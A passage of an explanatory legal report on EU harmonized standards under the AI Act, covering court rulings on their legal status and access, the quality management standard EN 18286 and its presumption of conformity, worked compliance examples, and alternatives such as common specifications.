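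In its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025), the European Commission found the objection procedure "too long, cumbersome and inefficient". Until the Commission decides on an objection, manufacturers can continue to rely on the standard. National authorities can still act against dangerous products in the meantime because the presumption is rebuttable, but only product by product.

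Withdrawal does not make products illegal, but a manufacturer that keeps using the standard must now demonstrate that its product complies with the law. The Commission informs the standards body and can ask it to revise the standard.

A citation can also end when a new edition replaces the old one. The Commission usually delays withdrawing the old edition's citation to give manufacturers time to adapt. Renewal is slow, and the 2025 evaluation found that most of the harmonized standards then cited were more than five years old. Age may do little harm in a standard for stuffed-toy seams, but a five-year-old test for an AI system could be older than the techniques used to build it, and the presumption would continue until the Commission acted.

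### James Elliott and the cracked building

A dispute over gravel clarified the legal status of these standards. In 2005 James Elliott Construction built a youth facility in Dublin, using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under the floors. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the repairs cost the builder €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*.

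James Elliott Construction sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt, for breach of contract. The contract required rock that met an Irish standard, which reproduced a harmonized European one, EN 13242 (RENFORCE Blog, Utrecht University, 2017). The Irish High Court found that the rock did not comply. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Irish Asphalt no longer disputed that pyrite had caused the damage. The Supreme Court's judgment in *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt Ltd* describes the remaining question as essentially which of the two companies had to pay.

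The Irish Supreme Court was unsure whether it could ask the Court of Justice of the European Union about the standard EN 13242, because national courts may refer questions about the acts of EU institutions and bodies, and CEN is a private association. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice decided that it could interpret the standard because it formed part of EU law. CEN had written it at the Commission's request to implement a directive on construction products, and the Commission had supervised the work and published the reference. Authorities then had to use the standard to establish whether the directive's presumption applied to a product. The court accepted that a manufacturer could prove compliance by other means, but held that this did not deprive the standard of its legal effects.

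James Elliott's claim, however, did not depend on the presumption. The directive required member states to presume that construction products with the CE mark were fit for use, so that the products could move freely between countries, but it did not harmonize the law of sales contracts. Irish law implied a term in the contract that the goods be of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose, and the Court held that an Irish judge did not have to apply the presumption when deciding whether the rock met that term. National law, not EN 13242, also governed how and when a party to the contract had to prove that the rock fell short of the standard, including the use of tests made after the building had cracked.

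Cuccuru's *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* treats the Court's power over standards and the effect of standards on contracts as separate sides of the judgment. The distinction also matters for software. If an employer buys a hiring system that performs worse than the contract promised, the provider could probably not defeat the employer's claim just by showing it had followed a cited standard.

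Lawyers disagreed about how far the *James Elliott Construction* ruling went. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* reads it narrowly, as being about which questions national courts may refer to the Court of Justice. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, saw it as a warning that the Court would more actively interpret standards and examine their legality. In July 2017 the European Parliament also called for more control and accountability.

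The Commission revised its template for standardization requests, wrote guidance for the officials who check standards, and moved citations of standards from the part of the Official Journal used for notices to the part used for legislation. It also told the Ombudsman that it had developed a handbook on standardization after the ruling, but the edition it cited dates from 2015, a year before the ruling.

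### Public.Resource.Org and free access

If a standard is part of EU law, people have a strong argument that they should be able to read it without paying. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org in California and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonized standards. Three came from the EN 71 series on toys, and the fourth concerned the release of nickel from coated objects. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

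On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that the standards formed part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the Commission should have recognized an overriding public interest in disclosing them. IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024) reproduces the Court's reasons, which include the rule of law, transparency and good governance. People may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. For example, parents who doubt that a chemistry set is safe can do little with a standard's number if they cannot see its limits for each substance.

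The Court decided the case on the public interest and did not examine the organizations' other argument, that the standards should not enjoy copyright protection. CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024) therefore announced that copyright was "not in question". This is true of the outcome, since the ruling did not abolish copyright in standards, but the Court did not confirm the copyright either. The dispute concerned requests for access to documents, so the judgment did not itself require anyone to publish every cited standard on a public website.

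The Commission now reads the case law broadly. Guillaume Roty, its head of standards policy, told a hearing in March 2026 that standards should be "public, free, and accessible" under the Court's rulings, according to highlights published by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body.

Standards bodies sell their texts, so free access threatens a source of their income. It has also caused a dispute with ISO and IEC, whose standards the European bodies often adopt. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a 2025 policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade, reported that since March 2024 nobody had offered the Commission a harmonized standard based on an ISO or IEC text for citation. The ruling, which was meant to make standards easier to read, may therefore have reduced the number that manufacturers can use to gain the presumption. ISO and IEC were still in litigation with the Commission.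 The dispute could also affect the AI Act, because JTC 21's work program includes prEN ISO/IEC 24970, a draft on logging based on an international text.

### Whether legal control is worth the delay

Industry groups argue that the Court's rulings have made standardization slower and less attractive. BusinessEurope (2026), a federation of employers' organizations, complains that increasing "judicialisation" complicates drafting, adds to delays and discourages companies from taking part. It also fears that the 2024 ruling has damaged relations with the international bodies, and it wants the EU to create a legal basis for compensating those who pay for standards.

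The Commission's 2025 evaluation supports part of this complaint. It found that a harmonized standard took six years on average, including three for drafting and consensus-building. It attributed the delays partly to recurring faults in the drafts combined with the controls introduced after the rulings. It concluded that the additional steps were necessary but had made the process more burdensome and less efficient.

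The evaluation does not show how many months the legal checks add. The checks cannot account for all of the three years outside drafting, and the Commission also blamed poor coordination, slow adoption of digital tools and a growing workload from new legislation. It is also hard to tell whether faulty drafts or strict checks caused a delay. If a standard would let a connected toy go without a password, the time spent dealing with that clause counts as delay, even though the draft was at fault.

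Consumer organizations want more public control of standards. ANEC (2025) argues that because standards are part of EU law, the regulation should state that the Commission has final responsibility for their compliance with EU law and fundamental rights. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer associations, proposes creating a board to scrutinize standards and having the Commission decide whether each one is legal. BEUC would also bar legislators from using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights.

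Some public control is well justified because a cited standard binds authorities that had no part in writing it, and a mistake in the text affects every product built to it. These reasons do not justify every step in the present procedure. A check at the end is especially disruptive, since the drafters may have to reopen a compromise that took years to reach. The Commission's early reviews of the AI drafts should reduce that disruption, but they also require officials to spend time on texts that will still change.

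In October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace Regulation 1025/2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonized standards and access to them among the problems behind the reform. The proposal would write the Court's rulings on free access into legislation and create dedicated repositories for reading the standards, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). To save time, the Commission also wants clearer deadlines, more use of specifications from outside the three recognized bodies, and interim documents that firms could use to support conformity while the full standard is in preparation. It estimates that these measures would cut the average preparation time from six years to four.

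The interim documents may be the most difficult part of the proposal. If they gave firms a presumption of conformity, the Court's reasoning would probably apply to them too, and the Commission would have to check them and give the public access. Without it, they would be quicker to produce but less useful to a firm that needs legal certainty. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal before it can become law.

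## Using a cited standard: the AI quality management standard EN 18286

In October 2026 the European Commission cited the first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management, meaning the policies, procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops, tests and monitors its products. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but it must still prove that the AI system itself meets the law.

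### From adoption to citation

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. BSI, the British standards body, announced its publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The Official Journal published the standard's citation on 14 October, in Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission publicized the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). For about three months, a provider could therefore buy the standard and follow it in full without gaining a presumption of conformity.

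EN 18286 appears to be the only standard cited for the AI Act as of early December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, gave providers time to prepare by postponing the main duties. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products such as lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

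### What the standard asks of a provider

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 that went to public enquiry, defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. Companies usually think of quality as meeting their customers' needs. A hiring system might satisfy employers by saving them weeks of work, but it could still be of poor quality under this definition if it wrongly rejects applicants with disabilities.

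The draft has seven chapters of requirements. The provider first identifies the rules that apply to it, decides which products and activities its quality management system covers, and sets a strategy for compliance. Top management then adopts a quality policy and assigns responsibilities. Further clauses deal with planning, staff competence, resources and communication.

The longest chapters cover the AI system's life cycle. During development, the provider must manage risks and data, control the design, test the system and prepare its documentation. After release, it must monitor the system, control changes, supervise suppliers, report serious incidents and correct faults. It must also review whether the quality management system works. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, the draft places particular emphasis on systems that keep learning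 after release, for which the provider must document and control planned changes.

The draft covers two kinds of risk in separate clauses. One clause covers risks to the functioning of the quality management system, such as losing the only employee who understands the test procedure. The other covers risks from the product. VDE explains that providers must identify, assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had found that ISO/IEC 42001 lacked this focus on people outside the company.

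A company that already has a quality management system does not need to build a second one. In the draft's example, a medical device maker can add the AI requirements to the processes it runs under ISO 13485, the usual quality standard in that industry. Two annexes match the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. A certified company can use these annexes to find documents it can reuse.

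### What Annex ZA covers

Annex ZA of EN 18286 covers Article 17(1) of the AI Act, which lists the elements of a quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. The law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that providers gain the presumption of conformity by complying with the mandatory clauses that the annex maps to these provisions.

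The table pairs each covered provision with the clauses of the October 2025 draft that deal with the same subject, and gives an example of what a provider of a hiring system might show an inspector. Some clause titles and numbers changed before publication, so a provider must take the exact clauses from Annex ZA of the 2026 edition.

| Provision of the AI Act | Clauses of the 2025 draft | Example for a hiring system |
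|---|---|---|
| 17(1)(a): compliance strategy, including modifications | 4.4, 9.3 | A rule for deciding which updates need a new conformity assessment |
| 17(1)(b): design control and verification | 8.3, 8.4 | Approval of a new ranking feature before engineers build it |
| 17(1)(c): development and quality control | 8.3, 8.4 | Records of code reviews |
| 17(1)(d): testing before, during and after development | 8.4 | A test schedule, with results for each version |
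| 17(1)(e): technical specifications and standards | 4.2, 4.4 | A list of standards used and the company's solutions where they fall short |
| 17(1)(f): data management | 8.5 | A procedure for collecting, labeling and deleting old applications |
| 17(1)(g): risk management | 8.1 | A register of possible harms to applicants |
| 17(1)(h): monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Regular reports from employers on rejected applicants |
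| 17(1)(i): reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | A named person who reports to the authorities, with deadlines |
| 17(1)(j): communication with authorities, customers and others | 7.3 | A procedure for answering a regulator's questions |
| 17(1)(k): record keeping | 4.5 | An archive with every version of each document |
| 17(1)(l): resources and security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 | A fallback if the supplier of the underlying model withdraws it |
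| 17(1)(m): accountability of management and staff | 5.1, 5.3 | A chart showing who can stop a release |
| 11(1), first sentence: technical documentation ready before sale and kept up to date | 8.7 | A complete file for the version now on sale |

Some rows of Annex ZA carry conditions, so a provider has to read the remarks as well as the clause numbers. Conditions make sense because the standard depends on others, and the draft has a separate annex on how it interacts with the remaining AI standards. Several elements of Article 17(1) also refer to duties elsewhere in the Act. For example, a quality management system must include "the risk management system referred to in Article 9" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 17*). Annex ZA does not list Article 9, so a provider can presume that its quality management system deals with risk management as Article 17 requires, but has to prove separately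 that its risk management meets Article 9.

The row on Article 11(1) covers even less than its title suggests, because it applies only to the first sentence, which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The rest of Article 11 and Annex IV of the Act set out what the documentation must contain and demonstrate, and EN 18286 does not cover them. A provider could therefore have the presumption of conformity for the timing of its documentation even if the documentation lacks important test results.

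Annex ZA leaves out Article 17(2) to (4), probably because these paragraphs adjust the duty for certain companies rather than add elements to the quality management system. Article 17(2) requires the system to be proportionate to the size of the organization. The 2026 amendments specifically mention small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", which have just outgrown that category. Companies of every size must still be rigorous enough to make their products comply. Article 17(3) lets companies combine the system with one that another EU law requires. Under Article 17(4), financial institutions can meet most of the duty by following their existing rules on internal governance.

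These omissions matter most to small providers. A company with ten employees may reasonably decide that one person can approve both the design and the tests. If a "shall" clause requires two people, the company cannot claim the presumption for that clause and has to explain why its simpler arrangement is proportionate under Article 17(2). The amendments also allowed all small and medium-sized companies to set up a quality management system in a simplified way, an option previously reserved for the very smallest. A company that uses this option may comply with the law without meeting every clause of EN 18286.

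The draft also contains a clause on environmental sustainability, although Article 17(1) does not mention the environment. The clause may come from Article 40(2), which requires the Commission to request documents on reducing the energy and other resources that AI systems use. A provider that wants to follow the whole standard has to apply the clause, but a provider that wants just the presumption of conformity needs it only if Annex ZA links it to a provision of the Act.

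### Whether the presumption extends to Article 17

The wording of the AI Act creates a difficulty for EN 18286. Under Article 40(1), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to conform with "the requirements set out in Section 2 of this Chapter". Section 2 of Chapter III contains Articles 8 to 15, which cover subjects such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 is in Section 3, which sets out the obligations of providers and other companies. Article 40(1) also extends the presumption to the obligations for general-purpose AI models, but does not mention Section 3 of Chapter III.

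Read literally, Article 40(1) gives EN 18286 a presumption of conformity only for the first sentence of Article 11(1), because that is the only provision in Annex ZA that belongs to Section 2. A provider that set up an entire quality management system according to the standard would be presumed only to have prepared its technical file on time and kept it current.

The European Commission's documents give the literal reading some support. Its 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC and an earlier draft of that request both describe the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15. Yet in both texts the Commission also requested a standard on quality management under Article 17. It may have wanted that standard for its practical value, or assumed that the presumption would follow from the citation. But an implementing decision cannot extend a presumption beyond the terms of the Act.

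The 2026 amendments suggest that legislators expected the presumption to be wider. Legislators added a paragraph to Article 40(2) on joint standards for the AI Act and other product laws, and it refers to a presumption of conformity for both Section 2 and Section 3 of Chapter III. This wording makes little sense if no standard can give a presumption for Section 3. But legislators left Article 40(1) unchanged, and a lawyer could argue that they would have amended it if they had wanted to extend the presumption.

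A change to the machinery regulation also supports the wider reading. The amendments moved AI in machinery largely out of the AI Act and ordered the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery regulation. These requirements must reflect Article 17 of the AI Act as well as Section 2. Until machinery has its own standards or common specifications for AI, an AI system that complies with the relevant standards cited under the AI Act will be presumed to meet the machinery regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. Legislators therefore seem to have thought that these standards could support duties taken from Article 17. It would be odd if EN 18286 gave a presumption on quality management to the maker of an AI safety component for a factory robot, but not to the provider of a hiring system under the Act it was written for.

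The wider reading is probably what legislators intended, and national authorities are likely to follow it, because the Commission has assessed the standard and cited it. A court could still give more weight to the words of Article 40(1), and providers cannot expect a ruling soon, since Article 17 does not yet apply. Even on the literal reading, EN 18286 would be useful evidence. The provider could show that it had followed detailed rules written for Article 17, but the authority would not have to presume that the provider complied.

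### A hiring system

Suppose a company with 80 employees sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment systems as high-risk. The company applies every clause of EN 18286:2026 that Annex ZA maps to the Act and satisfies the conditions.

On the wider reading of Article 40(1), the company may presume that its quality management system meets Article 17(1). It may also presume that it drew up its technical documentation on time and keeps it up to date.

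The company must prove everything else about the system. EN 18286 requires it to manage its data, for instance, but Article 10 also requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The company could carefully document how it collected 200,000 old applications and still have a dataset with very few applicants over 50. It must also show that the system performs well enough under Article 15, that recruiters can understand and overrule the ranking, and that the system keeps adequate logs. With no other cited standards to rely on, it must explain its own solution for each of these requirements.

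The technical file brings this evidence together. Under Annex IV of the Act, it must include a description of the system, its intended purpose and its development, the data, the test methods and results, the human oversight measures, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the product after sale. The company lists EN 18286:2026 among the standards it applied and describes how it met the requirements for which it used no harmonized standard. The company may use a simplified form that the Commission must create for smaller companies. The quality management system documents do not all have to be in the technical file, but the company must keep them and the file available to the authorities for ten years.

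The company does not need a notified body. According to *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, providers of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring systems, must use internal control. Under this procedure, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the company itself verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation against Section 2, and checks that the development process matches the documents. It then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

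Unlike a toy manufacturer, the provider of a hiring system uses internal control whether or not it applies a cited standard. It therefore has less reason to pay for full compliance with the standard, though it may still want legal certainty or a document that reassures customers. The Commission can adopt a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, to require a notified body for these systems as well. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

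The company has to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. It could avoid a new assessment for monthly retraining if it had planned the changes and their effects at the first assessment and described them in the technical file. If it later sold the same software for deciding which employees to promote, the original plan would probably not cover the new use.

### A remote biometric identification system

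Suppose another company sells software that compares faces in video footage with photographs of people banned from a stadium. This is remote biometric identification, which point 1 of Annex III covers. If the company also follows EN 18286 in full, it gains the same presumption as the provider of the hiring system.

The company has more to prove, because Section 2 contains special rules for such systems. Under Article 12, the logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Under Article 14, the design must ensure that the stadium does not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The company must also show how accurately the system recognizes different groups of people in poor light or from a difficult angle. A good quality management system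 should lead the company to run these tests, but following EN 18286 creates no presumption that the results are good enough.

The technical file has the same structure as the one for the hiring system. The company would need to describe the composition of the face database used in testing, the rates of false and missed matches, and the threshold at which the software reports a match. If the company lowers that threshold, the system will find more banned people but also stop more innocent fans, so the company should justify its choice of threshold in the file.

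Article 43(1) lets a provider of a biometric system choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonized standards, or common specifications where applicable, to demonstrate compliance with Section 2. Otherwise it must use a notified body. EN 18286 covers only one sentence of Section 2, so without cited standards or common specifications for the other requirements, this company needs a notified body.

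The notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, and then keeps the quality management system under surveillance. EN 18286 can make the quality management system easier to examine, because the notified body can check the company's procedures against a text that the Commission has accepted. The company may choose any notified body designated for its type of product. The 2026 amendments introduced codes for these designations. The stadium system would fall under AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for machine learning systems that process images and video.

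A company cannot choose its notified body if its system is intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. The market surveillance authority fills that role. The amendments also make the Commission responsible for assessing systems before sale when the AI Office supervises them and the law requires an outside assessment. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, developed.

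By December 2027, the Commission may have cited standards for the rest of Section 2. If the company applies them in full, it can then assess its own system. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the company needs a notified body only for the restricted part. But if the company itself chooses to apply only part of a standard, Article 43 requires the notified body procedure without that limit, so leaving out one clause on accuracy could lead to an outside examination of the whole system.

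Neither a notified body's certificate nor the CE mark entitles the stadium to use the software. The AI Act prohibits most real-time identification in public places for law enforcement, and data protection law limits what private companies may do with images of faces.

### How an authority could rebut the presumption

National authorities can check a provider's reference to EN 18286. Suppose applicants over 50 complain to a national equality body that the hiring system rejects almost all of them. Under the 2026 amendments, the body can ask the market surveillance authority for any of the provider's documents it needs for its work, and the authority must obtain them from the provider if necessary.

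The authority would first check whether the company had applied the standard. The company's quality manual might require a test for age discrimination before each release, while its records show that nobody tested the last three versions. This would be evidence that the company had not followed its own procedure, and the company could lose the presumption for the clauses on testing. A missing signature on one training record would be much weaker evidence, since it does little to show whether the quality management system as a whole works.

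If the company has instead applied every clause correctly, the authority would have to rebut the presumption by showing that the quality management system still fails to meet Article 17(1). For example, it might find that the company monitored complaints as the standard required, but that this method could not detect discrimination because rejected applicants never learned that software had ranked them. The fault would then be in the standard, and the safeguard procedure could lead to an objection against it, as with toys.

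The authority may not need to challenge the quality management system. EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity for data quality or the AI system's performance, so the authority can ask the company to prove that it meets Articles 10 and 15. It can also test the AI system with applications that differ only in the applicant's age. If the test shows a serious fault, the authority can order the company to correct it or take the AI system off the market, even if the quality management system follows every clause of the standard.

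Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority can act against a system that complies with all the requirements but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority does not have to rebut the presumption of conformity, because it accepts that the system complies.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake when citing EN 18286 is to claim too much. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* promotes the standard with the sentence "This standard changes everything" and describes it as a framework for "demonstrating conformity with the requirements of the EU AI Act". The same page is more precise where it mentions Article 17. A provider that advertised its hiring system as "compliant with the AI Act under EN 18286" would mislead customers, because the standard does not cover most requirements for the product. It could instead say that its quality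 management system conforms to EN 18286:2026, and name the provisions in Annex ZA.

A provider might also claim to have applied the whole standard when it has applied only part of it. Article 40(1) allows providers to rely on "parts" of a standard, so a provider that leaves out one clause keeps the presumption for everything else. But it must know which provision it has left uncovered. For example, a provider that buys its language model from another company might skip the clauses on suppliers because it considers the model someone else's responsibility. It would then have to show in another way that it manages its resources and security of supply under Article 17(1)(l).

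A company does not have to follow every part of the standard to gain the presumption of conformity. For example, the draft contains an annex on consulting people about fundamental rights, including how to estimate the effects on those concerned. The annex is informative, so its advice is optional unless a normative clause makes part of it compulsory. It may still be useful for a hiring system, where the people at risk are applicants whom the provider never meets.

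Finally, a provider may use the wrong edition. Companies that started early may have built their procedures around the October 2025 draft, which carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and can change without notice. They need to compare those procedures with EN 18286:2026, including clauses whose titles stayed the same. The problem can recur when CEN and CENELEC revise the standard, because the newest edition may not be the one cited in the Official Journal. A provider therefore has to check the Journal, not just the standards catalog, before it places a new version of its system on the market.

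## Complying without a harmonized standard

With only one standard cited so far, providers must find another way to show that they comply with most of the AI Act's product requirements. They can devise their own solutions, draw on standards and assessment catalogues that carry no presumption of conformity, or use the narrower presumptions in Article 42. The Commission could also adopt common specifications, which would have much the same effect as cited standards.

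### The provider's own solution

This route is based on point 7 of Annex IV, which covers the contents of the technical file. A provider that has not applied cited harmonized standards must describe in detail how it met the requirements of Section 2 and list any other standards and technical specifications it used. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, providers may ignore harmonized standards and interpret the legal text themselves, with the help of guides or legal opinions.

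The Act prescribes no method for demonstrating compliance without a harmonized standard, so the provider has to explain how its test results show that it meets the legal requirement. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The company with 80 employees that sells software for ranking job applicants might decide that its product should therefore rank equally qualified applicants alike regardless of age. It could test 5,000 pairs of applications that differ only in age, and allow the shortlisting rates of the two versions to differ by at most two percentage points. The company would then have to explain in its file why this test suits the product and why it set the limit at two points rather than five.

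The main risk is that an authority accepts every test result but rejects the limit. The company would probably find this out only after selling the system, because no outside body examines a hiring system in advance. It might then have to correct or withdraw the system. For a small or medium-sized company, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower. If this company had a turnover of €10 million, the maximum would be €300,000.

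A provider's own solution can also become outdated. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which legislators normally expect harmonized standards to reflect, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a later standard on bias calls for a test the provider has never run, the provider does not have to adopt the standard, but it will need a good answer when an inspector asks about the test.

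### Other standards and assessment catalogues

Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that, without a harmonized standard, a provider may use any European, international or national standard as evidence, or even a specification written inside the company. The legal basis is again Annex IV, and the provider must show why the standard it chose is enough to meet the requirement.

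An international standard can gain some legal effect indirectly if a cited harmonized standard contains a normative reference to it. Users must then apply both standards to obtain the presumption of conformity. A provider that applies only the international standard gets no presumption because, as Smith stresses, the effect comes entirely from the cited standard.

A provider or its customers may mistake a certificate for legal conformity. The hiring company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still have no evidence that its software treats older applicants fairly, because that standard covers how an organization manages AI.

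### A self-certified emotion recognition system

Assessment catalogues deal more directly with the product. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organization, on software that recognizes emotions in faces. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

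The software came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's expression and the film changes in response. Its developers no longer maintained the original code, so the researchers rebuilt it as a small neural network that sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. This baseline classified 53.88 percent of validation images correctly.

Further tests showed a problem that the accuracy figure had hidden: the model spread its confidence almost evenly over the four emotions, even when it chose the right one. Its confidence in its answers was only about 27 percent, compared with 25 percent for an even spread. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, and the maximum for four categories is about 1.39. The training images also showed mostly white and middle-aged people and lacked the demographic labels needed to test for fairness.

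The researchers then added a third set of images, labeled the faces by gender, race and age group, and trained a much larger network. They also simulated poor lighting and head coverings. The new model reached 68.19 percent accuracy on test images, above the required minimum of 60 percent, and its confidence rose to 78.7 percent. Accuracy was 69.78 percent for women and 66.22 percent for men, and the best and worst results by race differed by 7.85 points. The researchers concluded that the system satisfied the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

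Some of these results are less reassuring than the conclusion. For people aged 70 or over, accuracy was only 45.61 percent. The researchers did not close this gap because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. The new model may also be overconfident. If its confidence and accuracy were measured on the same images, its average confidence was about ten percentage points higher than its accuracy. The researchers counted the higher confidence as an improvement in reliability, but it does not help a viewer whose calm face the model classifies as angry. No cited standard gave them a way to judge whether 60 percent accuracy was enough or how large a gap between groups was acceptable.

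Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that their result falls well short of compliance with the AI Act. They assessed their own system, and on only two of the catalogue's six dimensions. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after sale and a formal conformity assessment that ends in an EU declaration of conformity. The provider would first have to check that the intended use is legal, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons.

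The researchers also call the lack of harmonized standards a fundamental gap. For most high-risk systems, the provider would only lose the presumption of conformity. But emotion recognition is in the same Annex III category as remote biometric identification, so its provider needs a notified body when there are no cited standards or common specifications for Section 2. Even a flawless self-assessment on all six dimensions therefore could not have completed the legal procedure.

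The exercise still led the researchers to find and fix faults, and it produced records of data, tests and known weaknesses that a provider could reuse in its technical file.

### Common specifications under Article 41

A common specification would give providers a presumption of conformity without a harmonized standard. The Commission would adopt it as an implementing act after consulting the Act's advisory forum of outside stakeholders and submitting the draft to a committee of member states. *Article 41*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows a common specification to cover the requirements of Section 2 or the obligations for general-purpose AI models. It does not mention Article 17, so a common specification could not replace EN 18286.

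The Commission must meet two conditions. First, it has requested a harmonized standard but not received a suitable one, because no standards body accepted the request or because the standard missed its deadline, dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights, or did not comply with the request. Second, no cited standard covers the requirements in question, and the Commission does not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period".

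CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, so for most topics the Commission could probably show that it did not get a standard on time. It would be harder to show that no standard is expected to be cited within a reasonable period. The Act does not define that period, and the Commission can hardly claim to expect no standard while JTC 21 is close to finishing a draft. If the Commission later cites a harmonized standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding parts of the common specification.

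A provider may depart from a common specification, but this is harder than departing from a standard. Under Article 41(5), reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, the provider must "duly justify" that its technical solutions meet the requirements to a level at least equivalent. Suppose a common specification required providers of hiring systems to test at least 1,000 applications from people over 50. A company that tested 300 would have to show that its method was at least as good. If the same number appeared in a harmonized standard, the company would only have to show that its method satisfied the Act. The main risk for the provider is therefore that the Commission's text becomes the minimum in practice. A member state that finds the specification inadequate can ask the Commission to amend it, but Article 41 gives companies no such procedure.

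The Commission has been reluctant to use this power for AI. In April 2025 its spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that it might consider temporary "alternative solutions" if the standards were late. In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" and might issue guidance instead. It valued standardization because the resulting standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. The Commission has since begun drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards are not ready by the 2027 deadline, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

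Guidelines could help the hiring company interpret the law, but following them would not give it a presumption of conformity, and providers of biometric systems would still need a notified body.

In other sectors the Commission has become more willing to write its own rules. Kommerskollegium, a Swedish agency, counted ten product laws that already provided for common specifications in 2025, and the Commission had proposed adding them to sixteen more. The agency accepted them as a fallback but criticized the proposal's vague conditions, which did not explicitly require the Commission to consider harmonized standards first. It also said it was unclear who would take part in the drafting. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, and other industry groups urged the Commission to speed up the existing system instead. For gas appliances, a European Parliament summary describes common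 specifications as a last resort for urgent concerns, available only until the revised standardization law takes effect.

The Commission's position on AI seems to have changed little since February 2026. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act mention common specifications among the tools that should be available in time, but do not oblige the Commission to adopt any. The Commission's October proposal for a new standardization law would clarify the use of common specifications as a back-up when full standards are not ready, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have adopted no common specification for the AI Act.

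### Article 42 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 42 gives a provider credit for specific kinds of evidence. Its first two paragraphs date from 2024, and the Official Journal of the European Union published the third in July 2026.

| Paragraph | What the provider must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| 42(1) | It trained and tested the system on data reflecting the geographical, behavioral, contextual or functional setting of its intended use | A presumption for Article 10(4), on data suited to that setting |
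| 42(2) | It holds a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference appears in the Official Journal | A presumption for the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 that the certificate or statement covers |
| 42(3) | The system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law | The system is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 |

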